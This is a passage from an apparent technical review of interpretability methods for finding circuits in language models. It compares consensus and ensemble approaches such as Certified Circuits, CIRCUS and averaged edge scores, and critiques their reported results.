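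| Model and task | Performance, no filter (higher is better) | Performance, filter | Distance, no filter (lower is better) | Distance, filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, IOI | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
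| Gemma-2-2B, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter raised performance in all six cases but moved the circuit further from the model in four of them. The distance may have grown because the filter removes many weak edges that the model uses, which matters most for the larger circuits on the curve. For an auditor who wants to know what the model does, distance from the model matters more than performance.

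The gain in performance was also inconsistent. For Qwen on multiple choice, the score was 1.39 with five resamples, 1.25 with 10 and 1.08 with 15, which is below the score without a filter. On the public test data, the filter beat the baseline in four of six cases when Nikankin and colleagues combined it with an optimizer that picks all the edges at once. In early experiments, that optimizer found sets of edges with much higher total scores than greedy selection did, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores differ from the edges' true importance, an error that resampling doesn't correct.

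The competition's organizers suggest in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that removing inconsistent edges may act as regularization, which stops a circuit from fitting quirks of the data. The team's combined entry had distance scores close to or better than the best baseline's on most of the private test data. But on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, its distance was worse, at 0.45 against 0.14 for standard EAP-IG.

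### The core that most Pythia circuits share

The 75 ACDC circuits for the copying task in Pythia models allow a direct comparison of strict and majority consensus. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of their five word-frequency conditions each edge appeared in. The strict core contains only edges found in all five.

| Model | Share of a circuit's edges found in all five conditions | Share of the circuit's accuracy that the strict core keeps |
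| --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M | 74% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 51% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 36% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 39% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 27% | 14% |

The strict core performed worse as models got larger. When Bayat Makou and colleagues instead kept edges found in at least three of the five conditions, they closed at least 99% of the gap between the strict core and the complete circuits in the four larger models. In the smallest model, the gap was too noisy to judge. The looser rule also recovered nearly all of the complete circuits' accuracy on subject–verb agreement in all five models.

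We would expect this if larger models contain more interchangeable paths, since strict consensus then discards all the alternatives. The majority core also has more edges, which by itself should raise its accuracy. Comparing it with single-run circuits of the same size would show how much of the improvement comes from voting.

Combining three runs with fresh sets of words by majority vote also helped, though less, raising accuracy by about five percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend this kind of vote for finding stable structure. Depending on the model, 57% to 82% of the edges in the strict core appeared in all three runs, compared with about 1% of the edges found in only one condition.

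All these runs used ACDC with the same kind of corrupted prompt. The core is therefore good evidence of what ACDC reliably finds on a copying task, but voting across runs would not remove a mistake built into ACDC.

### What Certified Circuits guarantee

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, go further and offer a mathematical guarantee that a circuit won't change. Their method can wrap any discovery algorithm:

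1. Make 1,000 subsamples of the dataset, deleting each example with probability *p*.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on every subsample.
3. For each edge or neuron, count the share of runs that include it.
4. Certify it as part of the circuit if it almost certainly appears in more than a share τ of such runs, and certify it as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than that share.
5. Abstain on everything else, which leaves it out of the circuit.

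The guarantee covers edits to the dataset, where one edit is adding, removing or replacing an example. If someone replaces *r* examples, a random subsample has lost all of them with probability *p*ʳ. In those cases, the algorithm sees exactly what it would have seen before the edit. The share of runs that include an edge can therefore fall by at most 1 − *p*ʳ. An edge that started above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − *p*ʳ) ≥ 0.5, which gives

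r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The settings for images are *p* = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. The guarantee then covers one edit, because log 0.55 / log 0.6 is about 1.17. With *p* = 0.99 and the same τ, it covers 59 edits.

Anani and colleagues state in their theorem that a certified decision stays the same after the edits, but their proof shows only that the edge keeps a majority of the votes. Suppose an algorithm includes an edge unless one odd prompt is in the data. On the original dataset, which lacks that prompt, the edge gets 100% of the votes. If someone swaps the prompt in and it appears in 40% of the subsamples, the edge's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority but below the 95% needed for certification, so the edge would drop out of a newly certified circuit. The proof does guarantee that no edge certified as inside the circuit becomes certified as outside it.

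The guarantee also doesn't cover most of the changes that matter to users, such as a different discovery method, another way of corrupting inputs, a different requested circuit size, or further training of the model. It shows that a circuit is stable, not that it is correct, so an algorithm that returned the same arbitrary edges for every dataset would get a perfect certificate.

The largest guarantees are for GPT-2 small, where Anani and colleagues used EAP-IG with 100 prompts per task. To guarantee stability under 42 to 59 edits, they deleted each prompt with probability *p* = 0.99, so a subsample contains one prompt on average and about 37% of subsamples contain none. If runs on those empty subsamples returned an empty circuit, no edge could appear in 85% of the circuits, so the procedure must handle them specially. If it redraws them, the deletions are no longer independent, though the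 proof assumes they are.

A circuit built from one-prompt votes keeps the edges that nearly every prompt needs, which works when all prompts engage the same parts of the model. But Wu and colleagues found that, for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, two groups of templates had almost no edges in common. Voting over an even mixture of the two would leave almost nothing to certify. This instability comes from the model itself, so removing unstable edges would remove the mechanisms that perform the task.

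In Anani and colleagues' tests, certification made circuits smaller without making them less accurate. EAP-IG needed 30% of GPT-2 small's edges to answer every ordinary IOI prompt correctly, while the certified circuit needed 12.9%. For Greater-Than, the figures were 4% and 1%. On the hardest of the prompts with added distractions, an IOI variant with a detour before the answer, the certified circuit got 91% right, EAP-IG's circuit 85% and the full model 79%. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, and they reported the best of nine combinations of *p* and τ on each test, so the six-point lead over EAP-IG may be partly luck.

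The gains on images look larger but are less informative about how the model works. For each class of image, such as "African crocodile", Anani and colleagues found the neurons in ResNet-101 (an image classifier) that matter for that class, switched off the rest and tested the model on images of the same class. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the certified circuits got 94% right, the uncertified ones 60% and the full model 7%. A circuit that is so much more accurate than the full model isn't describing the model. Because the test uses only images of the circuit's own class, a circuit that made the model answer "crocodile" to everything would score 100% on the crocodile images. For the ordinary test, Anani and colleagues also used the same images as for discovery.

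In that test, the strict vote beat a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 subsamples by a wide margin, the opposite of the Pythia result. The results probably differ because a strict rule can improve classification accuracy by dropping neurons that respond to other classes, whereas dropping an edge that carries the copied word breaks the behaviour on the copying task. In a vision transformer, whose architecture is closer to a language model's, the best accuracy of the certified and uncertified circuits differed by at most about two points.

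For ResNet-101, running the method with 1,000 subsamples took only 2.4 times as long as one ordinary run, because Anani and colleagues stored each image's scores and reused them. The same shortcut should work for EAP-IG, which averages scores over prompts, but not for ACDC, because each of its pruning decisions depends on the whole sample.

### CIRCUS: agreement across thresholds

Parekh's CIRCUS method prunes one attribution graph with *B* settings of the node and edge thresholds, and gives every edge an inclusion frequency:

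s(e) = (number of settings under which edge e survives) / B

An edge that survives seven of nine settings has a frequency of 0.78. Parekh calls edges with a frequency of 1 the core, those from 0.5 to just under 1 contingent, and those below 0.5 noise. The consensus circuit consists of the core edges.

Taking the consensus of several settings adds nothing when the settings are nested, meaning that each keeps every edge a stricter one keeps, because the only edges common to all of them are those of the strictest. When Parekh used three nested settings on Gemma-2-2B, the consensus was the strictest setting's circuit on all 50 prompts. He therefore also used crossed settings, whose circuits do not contain one another. With nine of these, the consensus was identical to a single setting's circuit on only eight of the 50 Gemma prompts and on none of the 20 prompts in Llama-3.2-1B.

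The main measure is influence retained, the total absolute weight of the circuit's edges divided by that of all edges in the graph. With nine crossed settings, the consensus retained 81% in Gemma and 89% in Llama, and was about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits. Parekh compared the consensus with two other selections of the same number of edges from the union. It beat the edges with the most influence on 47 of 50 prompts in Gemma and 19 of 20 in Llama, and it beat randomly chosen edges on 37 of 50 and 20 of 20.

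These comparisons are hard to interpret. No set of 200 edges can have a larger total weight than the 200 heaviest, so the consensus could win the first comparison only if edges were ranked by one measure of influence and scored by another. Parekh also reports that the core retains 78% of the influence and that the contingent edges carry 45%, which can't both be shares of the same total. The results against random edges are weaker than the abstract's claim that consensus circuits "consistently outperform" them. With five crossed settings in Gemma, the consensus won on only 20 of 50 prompts.

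The best evidence comes from a causal test on 20 prompts. Parekh replaced the activations of the nodes in the consensus circuit with their activations on another prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer.

| Patched nodes | Shift towards the other answer |
| --- | --- |
| All nodes in the union | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
| Equally many random nodes | 6.8 |
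| Equally many nodes with similar influence | 1.6 |

Patching the consensus nodes produced 57% of the shift from patching every node in the union, compared with 20% for random nodes, so the consensus contains nodes that matter. But the vote selects edges and Parekh patched nodes, so the experiment doesn't test the selected edges. Strangely, nodes matched to the consensus for influence did worse than random ones. The match may have been poor, because if the consensus already contains the strongest nodes, there may be few comparable ones outside it.

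In an analysis with 25 pruning settings, edges kept under all of them had on average about 70 times as much influence as edges kept under only one. This is almost inevitable, because every setting prunes by influence, so an edge with a high score passes both strict and loose thresholds. Knowing that an edge is often included may therefore add little to knowing its score. Inclusion frequency only weakly predicted the effect of removing an edge (a rank correlation of 0.29).

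A consensus circuit also depends on which settings the analyst chooses to combine, and this choice replaces that of a single threshold. The core had 625 edges with one set of three settings, 887 with another, and between about 180 and 265 with the set of 25. The circuit is therefore robust only relative to the chosen settings.

The best single setting for each prompt beat the consensus on 44 of 50 prompts in Gemma and 14 of 20 in Llama, though Parekh reports that the consensus's retained influence was always within two percentage points of the best setting's. He points out that an analyst can't know the best setting in advance. But retained influence can be calculated from the graph without knowing the right answer, so if the settings were ranked by that measure, an analyst could try them all and keep the best.

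Parekh's blog post about CIRCUS, *The Parliament in the Model*, describes a procedure that varies the attribution method, the examples and the threshold, and says the main experiments used a strict consensus of edges above 50%. The CIRCUS paper varies only the thresholds, and its strict consensus requires an edge to survive every setting. Readers who know only the blog post could easily take the results as evidence of agreement between methods.

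The newer abstract, for the ICML 2026 version, gives somewhat different figures. Parekh reports that the consensus is 28 times smaller than the union and keeps 86% of the graph's influence, and says the results also hold on 50 reasoning tasks. The advantage appears on 94% of prompts in Gemma and 95% in Llama, the same rates as the earlier version's 47 of 50 and 19 of 20 wins over the influence ranking.

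The new version also proposes sending the model's output to a person for review when the consensus circuit retains little influence. Parekh reports a precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.90. If 100 outputs needed review, the system would flag 90 of them, along with about 25 that didn't. Whether that is good depends on how many outputs need review. If 70% of them did, flagging everything would already give a precision of 0.70.

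### Averaging the scores of several methods

Combining different methods could in principle remove errors that remain when one method is repeated. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on IOI and multiple-choice questions in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. They took the average, a weighted average, the maximum and the minimum of the edge scores from EAP, standard EAP-IG and the EAP-IG variant that blends internal activations. Taking the maximum resembles a union of the circuits, and taking the minimum resembles an intersection. The plain average worked best.

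They also used edge pruning, a slower method that trains a gate for each edge and closes as many gates as it can while preserving the model's behaviour. They set the gates' starting values from EAP-IG's scores. The table shows the averages over the three combinations of model and task on the private test data.

| Method | Performance (higher is better) | Distance (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
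| EAP-IG | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of the three EAP variants | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 1.83 | 0.03 |

Averaging three closely related methods did no better than the best of them, and on multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5-0.5B it did much worse (0.79 against 1.15). Performance improved only when edge pruning, which works differently, was added, and most of that improvement came from edge pruning alone. This fits the example with shared false edges, since averaging can't correct errors that the methods share. But edge pruning isn't independent either, because it starts from EAP-IG's scores.

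No combination brought the circuits closer to the model's behaviour than EAP-IG alone did, but the distances were already so small that there was little room for improvement. Mondorf and colleagues also tried a less closely related method, which traces how information flows through the model, but left it out because its results were clearly weaker. Combining more diverse methods only helps if each is reasonably accurate by itself.

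Keeping only the edges that both ACDC and EAP-IG found would be a problem on the Pythia copying task. At equal sizes, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.28 (in the largest model) and 0.60 (in the smallest). In the largest model, the intersection would keep about 44% of ACDC's edges, and all of those edges would also be in an EAP-IG circuit that had only 2% accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues used EAP-IG to check their conclusions and didn't combine the two methods. Overlap with another circuit also doesn't always mean that a circuit is faithful, as Hanna and colleagues showed.

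Another option is to run several searches and keep the circuit with the best faithfulness score. But Geng and colleagues found that this score can be higher for the worse of two circuits from the same method, so this rule may discard the better one. The evidence for ensembles has the same weakness, because the competition ranked them by faithfulness.

### Does consensus improve an edit, a fix or an audit?

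No published experiment seems to have tested whether agreement between methods makes a circuit a more reliable basis for editing, robustness fixes or audits. Mondorf and colleagues combined methods but tested only how well the circuits reproduce a behaviour. Anani and colleagues tested circuits on unfamiliar inputs, but they used one discovery method at a time and ran the circuit alone instead of using it to repair the full model. Parekh's flag for human review comes closest to an audit, but it is based on agreement between thresholds, not between methods.

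It isn't clear that using a consensus circuit would improve an edit. The circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP overlap so little that the components they share may be too few to produce the behaviour. A fair test would compare the consensus circuit with an equally small circuit of one method's top-scoring components, and with a random set of components of the same size and kind.

Kasliwal and colleagues already select a fixed share of the MLP blocks' output channels for their refusal edits, so these edits would be a convenient place to start. An experimenter could choose the same number of channels by EAP-IG alone, by RelP alone, by the average of the two methods' ranks and at random, then repeat each edit with several seeds and prompt samples. Agreement between methods would have some practical value if using the average rank made the model refuse more harmful requests without refusing more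 harmless ones, or made the outcome vary less between repetitions.

For an audit, the experimenter should plant a known dependence, such as the use of an applicant's sex, along with a backup path, and count how often each rule misses part of it. Strict consensus would probably do badly, because it drops both paths if even one method misses them, as patching did in the loan example.
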